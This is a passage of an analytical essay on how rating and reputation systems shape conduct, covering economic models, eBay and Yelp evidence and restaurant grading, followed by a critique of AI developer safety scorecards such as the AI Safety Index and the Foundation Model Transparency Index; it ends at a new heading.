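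Dellarocas (2006), in *How Often Should Reputation Mechanisms Update a Trader's Reputation Profile?*, studies the same choice for online markets. He finds that, if the seller's profit margin is high enough, updating the seller's profile every k transactions with a summary of the last k ratings can produce more cooperation than publishing each rating immediately. Like patience in the table, a higher margin raises the value of future trade relative to the gain from cheating today. According to the R. H. Smith School of Business's *Research by Chrysanthos Dellarocas*, however, the longer the operator waits, the more buyers a fraudulent seller can cheat before anyone finds out.

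Frequent updating therefore does harm when honest companies often get bad ratings and have a lot of future business to lose. It does no harm if raters never give an honest company a bad rating, because honest companies then lose nothing to bad luck, which is the loss that batching reduces. Frequent updating is necessary for a company that may soon disappear.

This analysis covers only motivation. Everyone in the model knows that the company is the normal type, so clients learn nothing from the ratings and can wait for them without loss. Where sellers differ, early ratings are valuable. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) estimate from eBay data and a survey that 25 transactions are enough to predict a seller's type correctly more than 95 per cent of the time, even though the ratings are biased. If an operator released ratings in blocks of 25, a new seller's first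 25 buyers would miss nearly all of that information.

### How much weight to give the past

Most marketplaces summarise a seller's recent ratings in a count or an average. *Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments* (Dellarocas, 2003) models a system like eBay's, which publishes the number of bad ratings among roughly the last N. After each sale, the new rating replaces a randomly chosen one of the N, which stops the seller from exploiting the order in which old ratings expire.

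Buyers bid for an item in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. The seller then secretly decides whether to make an effort. The item is good with probability p = 0.9 if the seller makes an effort and q = 0.5 otherwise. Suppose effort costs the seller 1, δ is 0.99, and the second-highest bidder values a good item at 10 and a bad one at 0.

In the best equilibrium, a seller with no bad ratings always makes the effort and sells for 9. Each bad rating makes the seller less likely to make it, so buyers lower their bids. If N is 1, a bad rating lowers the price of the next sale by 2.53. If N is 10, it lowers the price by 0.28 but stays in the window for an average of ten sales. The total discounted loss is 2.53 in both cases. Effort costs 1 and reduces the chance of this loss by 0.4, a benefit that is also worth exactly 1 after one period's discounting.

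So the seller's highest payoff doesn't depend on N. It averages 7.75, compared with 8 for a seller who could commit to constant effort. The shortfall of 0.25 is (1 − p)/(p − q) times the cost of effort, the same loss as in the reporting game. Dellarocas proves that publishing the seller's entire feedback history wouldn't reduce this shortfall either. That result applies to ratings that buyers see as they come in, so it's compatible with his later finding on batches. *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard* (Dellarocas, 2005) likewise finds that the best achievable efficiency stays below what commitment would allow.

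A larger N requires a larger profit margin. For the best equilibrium to exist, a good item's value must be more than 6.3 times the cost of effort when N is 1, 6.9 times when N is 10, and 12.6 times when N is 100. A window of 100 ratings is too long if the value is 10 and the cost is 1. The required margins differ less across values of N when sellers trade so often that δ is almost 1.

Dellarocas thinks the model explains why so few eBay ratings are negative. In a sample of 36,233 transactions, Resnick and Zeckhauser had found that buyers gave negative or neutral ratings in under 1 per cent of cases. Dellarocas's model predicts 0.98 per cent if honest sellers disappoint buyers 1 per cent of the time and half of all transactions go unrated. But the match is weak evidence, because he chose the 1 per cent disappointment rate as plausible, and a market of mostly honest sellers would then produce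 about that many complaints. He accepts that buyers' fear of retaliation may also play a part.

In the model, the most efficient policy is to count missing ratings as good. As in the reporting game, this leaves the highest payoff unchanged, but sellers need a larger margin to reach it. Ignoring missing ratings, as eBay did, is equally efficient only if satisfied and dissatisfied buyers are equally likely to leave a rating.

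When buyers respond to an average rating in a fixed way, a longer window spreads the penalty for each lie over more sales. Aperjis and Johari (2010), in *Optimal Windows for Aggregating Ratings in Electronic Marketplaces*, consider systems that show a seller's average rating over a fixed number of past transactions, and look for the window that makes truthfulness optimal under the widest range of conditions. Suppose a lie gains the seller 1, and buyers pay 1.5 more for a perfect average than for an average of zero, with proportionate amounts in between. One lie then costs the seller 1.5/T in each of the next T sales. A seller with a discount factor δ of 0.9 stays truthful only if the window is at most 7 sales long, while for one with δ of 0.99 the limit is 85. An average over 85 sales is a much better guide to a seller's usual conduct than an average over 7, but it gives only patient sellers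 enough reason to stay truthful.

When sellers can change their names, longer windows lower an honest seller's payoff. If newcomers start with a clean record, a seller in Dellarocas's model will cheat, get a bad rating and re-register, so nobody ever makes an effort. Starting newcomers with N bad ratings, where N is the window's length, prevents this because a seller then gains nothing by re-registering. In the example, each of those ratings lowers an honest newcomer's lifetime payoff by 2.53. The total loss is about 0.3 per cent of that payoff when N is 1 and 3.3 per cent when N is 10, so the shortest window is now strictly the best.

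*Ratings design and Barriers to Entry* (Vellodi, 2026) studies a different problem, which is that buyers don't know the quality of new firms and prefer established ones with many good reviews. When prices are fixed, the operator can help newcomers by no longer recording reviews of a firm once its rating is high enough. Some low-quality firms then keep a top rating forever, but the prospect of a permanent top rating attracts so many new firms that consumers gain overall. If prices can adjust, full transparency is best. Quality in this model is fixed and firms make no hidden choices, whereas in the reporting game a company with a permanent top rating would shade every report.

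### Ratings designed to motivate

In Dellarocas's model, buyers already know the seller's ability, so they learn nothing about it from ratings. In *Motivational Ratings*, Hörner and Lambert (2018) look for the rating that produces the most effort when nobody, including the worker, knows the worker's ability. Output in each period is the sum of effort, ability and random noise. Employers see only a rating, and pay in advance for the output they expect. The worker therefore makes an effort now to look more able later. If employers could perfectly distinguish effort from ability, the worker would lose this motive, because past effort doesn't help predict future output.

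This gives the rater a reason to blend different kinds of evidence. Suppose one measurement depends only on effort and another only on ability, each with noise of variance 1, and ability has a variance of 8. If the rater publishes both, employers ignore the first and the worker makes no effort. If the rater publishes only their sum, an extra unit of effort raises the worker's next wage by 0.8. The sum gives a slightly worse estimate of ability, since it explains 80 per cent of the variation, compared with 89 per cent for the second measurement alone.

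The same reasoning applies to old and new evidence. Suppose a worker with a discount factor of 0.5 is employed for three periods. Employers in the second period see the first period's output, but those in the third see only a rating that combines the first two outputs. Ability and noise have the same variances as before, and effort costs half its square. The table compares three sets of weights.

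| Weight on first output | Weight on second output | Total effort | Variation in ability that the final rating explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 94% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.89 | 89% |
| −0.35 | 1 | 0.92 | 75% |

Equal weights give the best estimate of ability, but the most motivating rating gives the older output a negative weight. Both outputs reflect the same ability, so subtracting part of the first from the second cancels some of ability's effect on the rating. Employers must scale up the remaining effect to estimate ability, which also increases the reward for second-period effort. First-period effort loses some of its reward, but an impatient worker hardly values a reward two periods away. As the worker becomes more patient, the most motivating weights approach equality.

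Hörner and Lambert prove that the most motivating rating is always linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of past observations. A little more effort raises an observation by the same amount whatever the worker's luck, so the worker cares only about how strongly, on average, the wage rises with each observation. For any complicated rating, some weighted sum has the same average effects. When ability and noise are normally distributed, this sum is just as closely related to ability and contains less irrelevant variation, so employers respond to it at least as strongly. Adding random noise to a rating makes employers discount it.

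When the relationship has no fixed end, the best rating combines two running totals. One is the rater's own estimate of the worker's current ability, updated by Bayes' rule. The rating needs this component because employers would ignore a rating unrelated to ability. The other, which Hörner and Lambert call the incentive state, discounts past observations at the worker's own discount rate, because a worker deciding whether to make an effort today gives less weight to its effect on more distant ratings. The rater can update each total from its previous value and the latest observation, but the published rating alone isn't enough to predict the next one, so two workers with the same rating may have different prospects.

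This design depends on employers not seeing old ratings. If employers can see them and the rater has only one source of information, the best public rating is fully transparent. The rater must also commit to the formula, and may have to reward useless work if it can't encourage useful work otherwise. Effort in the model has no moral content. It could represent careful checking of reports, but the worker's aim is to look able, and employers allow for the effort they expect, so nobody is deceived on average.

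A rater who only wanted to inform people would choose different weights. In *Aggregation of Consumer Ratings*, Dai, Jin and colleagues (2012) adjust Yelp's restaurant averages for differences in reviewers' strictness and accuracy, the influence of earlier reviews, and changes in quality. They report that even a simple algorithm can be much more informative than the ordinary average. Their weights depend on how restaurants and reviewers behave, whereas Hörner and Lambert's also depend on how impatient the worker is, which would not help a customer judge a restaurant.

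### How many grades to use

*Optimal Ratings and Market Outcomes* (Hopenhayn and Saeedi, 2019) asks where an operator should put the boundaries between grades when sellers' quality is fixed. Ratings help by moving sales from worse sellers to better ones. More grades always increase the total gain to buyers and sellers, so the only reasons to use few are simplicity and the cost of collecting information.

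If each seller's supply rises in proportion to the price, finding the best boundaries between grades is a k-means clustering problem, which means sorting data into groups whose members are as close as possible to their group's average. With two grades, the boundary must lie halfway between the average quality of the sellers above it and the average quality of those below.

Suppose quality follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so that most sellers are mediocre and a few are excellent. The right cutoff for the certificate is then 1.59, which 20 per cent of sellers exceed. Those sellers average 2.59, and the rest average 0.59. If quality were spread evenly between two limits, half the sellers would earn the certificate.

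In Hopenhayn and Saeedi's computations, two grades capture between 46 and 77 per cent of the gain from full information, depending on how quality varies. When quality is evenly spread and supply is proportional, two grades capture 75 per cent of the gain, three 89 per cent and five 96 per cent.

The best boundary also depends on how easily good sellers can expand. If supply responds more strongly at higher prices, the certificate should be harder to earn, because certified sellers can take over more of the market. If sellers can't expand at all, a certificate mostly changes who earns more. Buyers don't always benefit from better information. When supply is proportional to price, sellers get the whole gain, and when supply flattens out at high prices, buyers lose.

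When effort is hidden, a seller far above or below a rating boundary has little reason to try harder. In Saeedi and Shourideh's (2020) *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard*, sellers choose their effort after the rater announces the system. Quality depends partly on luck, and buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth. The rater charges a fee and wants to maximise its revenue.

In one example, quality ranges from 0 to 1, and half the sellers find effort more costly than the rest. If the rater reveals quality exactly, the two kinds of seller choose efforts of 0.5 and 0.8, and the rater can charge 0.25 without driving either away. If it gives every product above 0.353 the same top grade and reveals quality exactly below that, it can charge 0.259, because the shared grade transfers income to the sellers with higher costs, who would otherwise refuse to pay more. But efforts fall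 to 0.458 and 0.59. Average quality, which equals average effort here, falls by 19 per cent, while the rater's revenue rises by about 4 per cent. A coarse scale that suits a fee-charging rater can therefore reduce sellers' effort as well as the information in the ratings.

If sellers can't manipulate the measurements, the rater's best system in Saeedi and Shourideh's model is always a scale of this general kind, which gives a single grade to everything in some ranges of quality and reveals the exact quality in the ranges between them. This changes when sellers can pay to alter the measurements. The price jumps at a sharp boundary between grades, so a seller just below it gains a lot from a small falsification, like the Gujarat plants whose auditors recorded pollution just under the legal limit. When the cost of falsifying rises with the square of the change, the best system avoids such jumps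 by making some grades partly random, so that a slightly better measurement brings a slightly better chance of a high grade.

Randomness gives buyers less accurate information about any one seller, and even the best rating system in the model doesn't eliminate falsification. This is because a price that rises with measured quality rewards both effort and falsification, so a rater can't remove all incentive to falsify without also removing the incentive to improve.

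## How do rated parties exploit a score, and what does the evidence show?

A seller can have a better score than it deserves without falsifying any measurement. This can happen when a score counts only the lies that somebody catches, or when buyers give good ratings in return for low prices.

### When the score misses most lies

Arcaklioglu and Eksin's *Dynamic Persuasion*, the source of the earlier example of a censored record, also shows where such a score settles. In their main example, a seller of second-hand phones either admits that a phone is faulty and makes no sale, or lies and is caught with probability γ. The seller has a public score between 0 and 1 that changes only after an admission or a caught lie. An admission moves it a small fraction ρ of the way towards 1, and a caught lie moves it the same fraction of the way towards 0.

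Suppose the seller lies about a share u of its faulty phones and its score is r. For each faulty phone, admissions raise the score by (1 − u)ρ(1 − r) on average, and caught lies lower it by uγρr. The score comes to rest where these are equal, which gives

**r = (1 − u)/(1 − u + γu).**

With u at 0.5 and γ at 0.3, the resting score is 0.5/0.65, or 0.77, although the seller is honest about only half of the faulty phones. Neither ρ nor the share of phones that are faulty affects this result. The gap between the score and the seller's true honesty is largest when u is 1/(1 + √γ). For γ = 0.3, the seller then lies about 65 per cent of faulty phones and still has a score of 0.65. A seller who lies about only 10 per cent of faulty phones has a score of 0.97, which makes it look as if it lies about only 3 per cent of them.

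Arcaklioglu and Eksin assume that the buyers in this model take the score at face value, though they cite evidence that scores on real platforms are inflated. They don't claim that this behavior is an equilibrium.

Suppose 30 per cent of the phones are good, and the share of buyers who buy a phone equals the chance they give it of being good. Buyers who see a score of 0.77 think the seller lies about 23 per cent of faulty phones, so they give a phone described as good a 65 per cent chance of being good. The seller describes 65 phones in every 100 as good, 30 truthfully and 35 falsely, and sells 65 per cent of them, or about 42. If it were always honest, it would sell only the 30 good phones. If it always lied, its score would fall to zero and it would again sell 30.

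Buyers who know γ can work back from the score to the lying rate, which is

u = (1 − r)/(1 − (1 − γ)r).

For a score of 0.77, this gives a lying rate of one-half. These buyers realise that only 30 of the 65 phones described as good really are, so they buy 46 per cent of them. The seller is back to 30 sales, because its entire gain came from buyers' failure to correct the score. A rough estimate of γ removes only part of the error. Buyers who think γ is 0.6 when it is 0.3 infer a lying rate of one-third instead of one-half.

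The next table applies Arcaklioglu and Eksin's formulas to the same example and shows how the seller maximises its sales when buyers take the score at face value.

| Chance of catching a lie | Faulty phones the seller lies about | Resting score | Sales per 100 phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71% | 0.89 | 64 |
| 30% | 50% | 0.77 | 42 |
| 80% | 38% | 0.67 | 32 |

Better detection makes the seller more honest but lowers its score, so ranking these three markets by score would put the least honest seller first and the most honest last.

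### Whether to build trust and then spend it

In the basic model, the seller can't do better by alternating between honesty and lies, first building up a high score and then running it down. At any given score, each lie adds the same number of expected sales and lowers the score by the same expected number of points, however often the seller is lying. If the seller lets its score fall from 0.8 to 0.7, it gets some extra sales during the fall but has to give up just as many to get back to 0.8.

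Once these cancel, a cycle earns an average of what the seller could earn by holding its score steady at each level along the way. In the example, a steady score of 0.5 brings 39 sales per 100 phones, 0.77 brings 42 and 0.95 brings 36, so a seller that moves between these levels averages fewer sales than one that stays at 0.77. This argument is exact when the score moves slowly. In simulations with ρ at 0.05, a seller that lied whenever its score was above a fixed cutoff came within about 0.2 per cent of the best possible result.

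A seller can still profit once from an existing high score. At the same speed, running a score down from 0.95 to 0.77 yields about seven extra sales. This gives a dishonest seller a reason to buy an established account.

A seller can profit from repeated cycles of honesty and dishonesty when trust is worth more at some times than at others. A shop might, for example, be honest in the autumn and dishonest just before Christmas. In one simulation, demand rose and fell by half around its average over a season of 200 periods. A seller that timed its lies to the peak had demand-weighted sales 5.4 per cent higher than with the best constant cutoff. The gain was 1.3 per cent for a season of 400 periods and negligible for one of 1,000.

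Cycling between honesty and lying can also be profitable if every switch has a fixed cost, although a seller who can lie at random at a constant rate avoids that cost. The cycles under limited records arise instead because buyers reason about what the seller will do next.

### Buying good ratings with low prices

*Harvesting Ratings* (Johnen and Ng, 2024) studies sellers who get good ratings by charging low prices. Buyers honestly rate value for money, but later buyers can't see what earlier buyers paid.

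Suppose a seller is in business for two periods. Its product is equally likely to be worth 10 or 4, and only the seller knows which. A buyer leaves a good rating if the product is worth at least 2 more than its price, because leaving a rating takes effort that the buyer values at 2. Production costs nothing.

A good seller charges about 7.2 in the first period and gets a good rating. A bad seller can charge the same price, but then it disappoints its buyer, gets no rating and can charge only 4 in the second period, for a total of 11.2. It can instead "harvest" a good rating by charging just 2 at first, and then charge the 9.2 that buyers will pay a well-rated seller. This also earns 11.2, so the bad seller is willing to do either.

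In equilibrium it harvests about 15 per cent of the time. It can't harvest much more often, because buyers would then pay less for a good rating. About 13 per cent of good ratings belong to bad sellers.

If the platform introduces one-click ratings, which reduce the buyer's effort from 2 to 1, a bad seller can now harvest at a price of 3, and does so about 32 per cent of the time. There are more good ratings than before, but 24 per cent of them go to bad sellers. Buyers in the first period gain from the low prices, and Johnen and Ng find that consumers prefer somewhat informative ratings to fully informative ones.

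The published version of *Harvesting Ratings* adds an established competitor whose quality everyone knows. If bad newcomers harvest too often, buyers won't choose even a well-rated newcomer over this competitor, so even good newcomers stay out of the market. Platforms could prevent harvesting by showing the price each reviewer paid. They could also make rating take more effort, but good newcomers would then get fewer ratings.

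*Harvesting Ratings* cites an estimate by Luca and Reshef that a 1 per cent price increase on Yelp lowers average ratings by 3 to 5 per cent. The estimate can hold only for small price changes, because at that rate a 10 per cent increase would cut a restaurant's rating by roughly a third or more.

It also cites an experiment in which Cabral and Li paid eBay buyers one dollar to leave any rating, good or bad, and negative ratings fell by 22 per cent. Buyers may rate more favourably when rating is easier, or they may just have been grateful for the dollar, which Johnen and Ng note amounted to a 25 per cent discount. Both results show better scores, but neither shows whether conduct improved.

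### Milking a reputation in the laboratory

In *Maintaining vs. milking good reputation when customer feedback is inaccurate*, Mir Djawadi, Fahr and colleagues (2018) tested whether people exploit a good reputation when doing so doesn't pay. The 206 subjects, all students at the University of Paderborn in Germany, played sellers, and a computer played the customers.

In each of at least 40 rounds, a student chose to supply high quality at a cost of 50 or low quality at a cost of 35. The customer then left a good or bad rating, with fixed chances of a mistake. The price in the next round was 75 if the last three ratings were all good, 65 if two were, 55 if one was and 45 if none was.

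A good rating instead of a bad one therefore raised the price by 10 in each of three rounds, or 30 in total. High quality cost 15 more, so it was worth supplying if it raised the chance of a good rating by more than 50 percentage points. The table shows the average profit per round from each constant strategy, calculated from these prices and costs.

| Chance of a good rating after high quality | Chance after low quality | Profit from always high | Profit from always low |
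|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 23.5 | 11.5 |
| 95% | 30% | 23.5 | 19 |
| 70% | 5% | 16 | 11.5 |
| 70% | 30% | 16 | 19 |

To maximise profit, a student should have chosen high quality every time in the first three groups and low quality every time in the fourth. The current price was irrelevant because the customer paid it whatever the quality, and choosing low quality saved 15 whether the price was 75 or 45.

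Students chose high quality more often when ratings were more accurate. A significant share of them also "milked" their reputation. They supplied low quality when the price was high, waited for bad ratings to bring the price down, and then supplied high quality until it recovered. Sellers in earlier experiments had exploited a good record after it stopped updating, but these students did so while every rating still affected their future prices, even though it reduced their expected profit.

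This is evidence about conduct itself, because the experimenters knew the true quality of every sale. It suggests that accurate ratings improve conduct, and that sellers may cycle between good and bad conduct even when a steady policy would in theory earn more. But the students chose a level of quality instead of making claims about it, and low quality harmed nobody. The computer also kept paying 75 after three good ratings, whereas human customers might have learned to expect milking and offered less.

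### eBay sellers after a first complaint

In real markets, researchers rarely see what a seller did, so they infer it from ratings, sales and departures. Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, compiled histories of eBay sellers. A seller's weekly sales grew by 5 per cent on average before its first negative rating and shrank by 8 per cent afterwards. Further negative ratings arrived 25 per cent faster than the first but had much less effect on sales. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave the market, and just before leaving, sellers received more negative ratings than their lifetime average.

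The fall in sales shows that sellers had something to lose from a first complaint. Later complaints may have arrived faster because sellers took less care once they had lost their clean record. But Hui and colleagues offer another explanation. In their eBay data, a negative rating for a seller with a good record makes later buyers more likely to leave a rating, especially if they had a bad experience themselves. The second complaint would then arrive sooner even if the seller behaved as before. In the phone example, the first caught lie raises γ for the next one.

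The bad ratings just before departure could mean that a seller has decided to leave and is exploiting what remains of its reputation, or that its business is failing and it can no longer deliver on time. The study shows that badly rated sellers tend to leave and suggests that their conduct gets worse just before they do. It doesn't show that ratings made the remaining sellers behave better.

### When eBay stopped sellers from retaliating

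A rule change at eBay in May 2008 provides better evidence on that question. Until then, buyers and sellers rated each other, and many buyers kept quiet about a bad purchase because the seller could retaliate with a bad rating. The new rule allowed sellers to give buyers only a positive rating or none.

Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, used this change to test whether franker complaints improve sellers' conduct or drive bad sellers away. They needed a measure of conduct that the change didn't affect directly, and eBay had introduced one a year earlier. Buyers could give sellers one to five stars for the accuracy of the description, communication, speed of delivery and delivery charges. eBay published only averages over the last 12 months, for sellers with at least ten such ratings, so sellers couldn't tell who had marked them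 down.

In May 2007, the researchers drew a sample of about 15,000 users selling in five categories, including laptops, model trains and trading cards, and followed them until July 2009. Among the 5,224 sellers with enough star ratings to analyse, the average rose from 4.71 to 4.76 after the change. Ratings were so close together that this 0.05-star rise was like moving from about the 40th percentile to the 60th. Sellers who had been below the median improved by 0.09 stars, and those above it by 0.03. All four kinds of star rating followed similar paths, so the improvement seems to include more accurate descriptions as well as better delivery.

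About 1.2 per cent of the sellers left each month, and the change had no statistically significant effect on this rate. But the estimate is not very precise, and the data are consistent with an increase of up to about 0.4 percentage points, a third of the usual rate.

Klein and colleagues suggest that bad sellers stayed because improving took them little effort. They examined 470 negative comments from buyers, all left before the change. Communication problems came up in 43 per cent and slow delivery in 12 per cent, and both are usually easy to fix. But 38 per cent were about items that never arrived, which may be harder to put right.

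Buyers who no longer feared retaliation were less likely to give a bad seller a good rating. In the reporting game, the change lowered q, and sellers responded as the theory predicts. The study is evidence that the same sellers behaved better, with no clear sign that bad sellers left.

The study's main weakness is that eBay changed the rule for everyone at once, so there was no comparison group on the site. Anything else that improved service in the summer of 2008 would look like an effect of the new rule. The star ratings had hardly been rising before the change, so a long-term trend is an unlikely explanation. Because the ratings are buyers' opinions, the result also assumes that buyers did not become more generous.

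The ordinary ratings, which the site displayed more prominently, at first became more negative because buyers could now complain freely about purchases they had made before the change. Someone who looked only at those ratings would have thought sellers were getting worse just as they began to improve. In the phone example, too, better detection lowers the score of a more honest seller.

### Fake reviews

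Sellers can also fake sales to themselves. Jurca and Faltings point out that this defeats systems in which a bad rating lowers a seller's prices for a fixed number of sales. Suppose one bad rating lowers the price of each of the next ten sales by 0.30. A seller can cheat a real customer and then stage ten fake sales, after which the bad rating no longer counts. Faking the sales is worthwhile whenever each one costs less than 0.30, so a platform that charges a substantial fee for every sale is harder to manipulate than one that lets anyone leave a review.

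The reward for a better rating can be large. Klein and colleagues cite Anderson and Magruder (2012), who found that an extra half star on Yelp made restaurants sell out 19 percentage points more often.

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) studied about 1,500 products whose sellers recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups. The reviewers bought the products on Amazon, left positive reviews and got their money back. Average ratings and the number of reviews rose significantly, but only for a short time. After the sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products. This suggests that most of these products were low quality and disappointed real customers.

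These sellers clearly raised their scores without improving their conduct. The later one-star reviews show that real buyers can eventually correct a rating, but only after some of them have been cheated. That correction may not bother a seller who can withdraw the product and relaunch it under another name. The study covers only sellers who recruited reviewers openly enough for researchers to find them, so it can't show how common fake reviews are.

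### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

Official grades might be harder to exploit because a public inspector isn't selling a product or looking for a bargain. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade in their windows. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose and that customers began to respond to differences in hygiene.

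Higher inspection scores alone wouldn't prove that kitchens were cleaner. An inspector who knows that one more deduction will take away a restaurant's A may overlook a dirty shelf, much as the auditors in Gujarat recorded pollution just below the legal limit. Jin and Leslie therefore also looked at hospital records, which don't depend on inspectors. They compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999 and found that grading reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by about 20 per cent. They concluded that restaurants had become cleaner, and that the fall in admissions was too large to come only from customers moving to cleaner restaurants.

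Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, disputed the health result after extending the hospital data and adding records of illnesses that doctors must report by law. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before Los Angeles introduced its grades. Illness was therefore likely to fall afterwards even without them, and it would fall further in Los Angeles than in the north, where the outbreak had been less severe. The same method showed the same apparent benefit in other Southern California counties, none of which had changed its grading.

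The reanalysis removes the main evidence that the higher inspection scores reflected cleaner kitchens, but it doesn't show that grades had no effect on hygiene. A modest improvement might be too small to see in hospital admissions, since people also catch these illnesses at home. There is still good evidence that scores improved and that customers paid attention to them. That attention gives restaurants a reason both to clean their kitchens and to press inspectors for an A.

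## What can safety scorecards and audits establish about AI developers?

Companies that develop advanced AI publish test results for new models, promise precautions for more dangerous ones, and decide which accidents to report. Customers, job applicants and legislators can rarely check what the companies say about safety, so several organisations grade the companies. These organisations mostly read documents that the developers wrote, rather than inspecting the developers' work directly.

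### Three scorecards

The best-known grades are in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute's largest gift came from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Elon Musk, who later founded xAI, gave it $10 million in 2015.

For the latest edition, the institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent a survey to all nine companies, five of which answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each of six domains and then averaged the domain scores. It publishes two editions a year, and *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the previous one on 2 December 2025.

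*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies only on what they disclose. A company can earn a point for each of 100 items. For one of these points, it must name the program that collects web pages for training and explain how website owners can opt out, according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*. A company that does this earns the point whether or not the program behaves as described. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, but the team had already finalised the scores, and a colleague independently reviewed his work.

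*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades safety frameworks, the policies in which developers explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, used criteria from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. A company that copied its peers' best provision on each criterion would score only 51 per cent. SaferAI helped write the framework that came third, which belongs to the Emirati company G42.

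| | AI Safety Index | Foundation Model Transparency Index | SaferAI's framework ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safety practices of 9 companies | Disclosure by 13 companies | Written policies of 12 companies |
| Indicators | 37 | 100 | 65 |
| Scorers | Seven outside experts | University researchers | Four SaferAI researchers |
| Possible scores | 13 letter grades | 0 to 100 points | Seven levels per criterion |
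| Edition | July 2026 | December 2025 | December 2025 |
| Highest | Anthropic, C+ | IBM, 95 | Anthropic, 34% |
| Middle | Median D- | Mean 40 | Median 18% |
| Lowest | Mistral, F | xAI and Midjourney, 14 | Cohere, 8% |

### How noisy the grades are

The Future of Life Institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders can't measure how much the experts disagree. But some small differences in its results clearly mean little. OpenAI's average of 2.28 fell just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. If four experts graded each domain, one expert raising one grade from C to C+ would add 0.0125 to the overall score, so two such changes would have given OpenAI a C+. With all seven experts grading every domain, it would have taken three. The institute's report gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

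Suppose an expert's grade typically differs from the panel's average by 0.7, or about two steps on the scale. With four experts and six domains, the random error is about 0.14 in a company's overall score and about 0.2 in the difference between two companies. Anthropic's lead of 0.38 over OpenAI is nearly twice that, while Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba Cloud is too small to rank the two. The true error could be smaller, because a strict expert marks every company down, or larger, if an expert's general opinion of a company affects several domains.

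SaferAI's ratings are easier to check, because Stelling and colleagues publish a score, a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion. Anthropic scored one percentage point more than OpenAI, and Meta one more than Google DeepMind. Raising one criterion of average weight from "partially addressed" (25 per cent) to "moderately addressed" (50 per cent) adds about 0.4 points to a company's total, so three such changes would be enough to reverse either order.

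Five companies appear in both scorecards, which rank them in the same order except that Google DeepMind and Meta swap places. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent raters, because the institute built its section on safety frameworks from SaferAI's indicators and used evidence that SaferAI supplied, although its own experts did the grading. A third rater, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. Stelling and colleagues say the difference arises because they count only what the frameworks commit companies to, while others also count research and published test results.

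Changes in method add noise between editions. The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the researchers had also added indicators and made several existing ones harder to satisfy, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) presents the fall as significant, while Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) advises caution because of these changes. The list of companies changed too. Without xAI and Midjourney, which the researchers scored for the first time in 2025, the average would have been almost 45, so those two companies account for about a quarter of the drop.

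All these errors would matter less if the evidence were reliable. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Its experts also disagreed about how to interpret the lack of information on whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation. This is another example of the censored record, since a company where employees are afraid to speak may look the same as one where they have nothing to complain about.

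### How little of a grade concerns honesty

By a generous count, four of the 37 indicators in the AI Safety Index are directly about honesty. They cover whether outsiders review a company's safety evaluations, whether it has kept a pledge from a 2024 summit in Seoul to write a safety framework, whether it reports serious incidents to governments, and how it has responded to incidents that became public. If the experts weighted every indicator within a domain equally, these four would make up 8 per cent of the overall grade. A company that got the lowest mark on all four and an A+ on everything else would get an A- overall.

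Most of the other indicators measure effort, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, or disclosure, such as publishing the standing instructions a company gives its model. Both matter for safety, but a company can do well on one and badly on the other. The experts did comment on honesty, finding that the reassuring public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match the companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation.

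Under SaferAI's method, a company that makes firm promises and breaks them could score higher than one that makes modest promises and keeps them. Stelling and colleagues give less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will", which is reasonable, because nobody can hold a company to a vague promise. But they assume each company will follow its framework.

They acknowledge this weakness and give xAI as an example. xAI had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally contains them. The draft framework had also set specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber tests. The final version, published in August 2025, left out the thresholds.

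California's SB 53 gives large AI developers an incentive to make vague promises. It requires them to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. What counts as a violation is still legally unclear, but vague promises are harder to violate than precise ones.

The closest thing to a count of kept promises covers the voluntary commitments that 16 companies made to the White House from July 2023 onwards. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*, an unsigned summary, puts average compliance at 53 per cent. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 per cent and the next eight 45 per cent. For protecting model weights (the numbers in a trained model), the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. But companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting their weights, as the Future of Life Institute points out, so some of those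 11 may have kept the commitment without disclosing it.

### A promise withdrawn before it fell due

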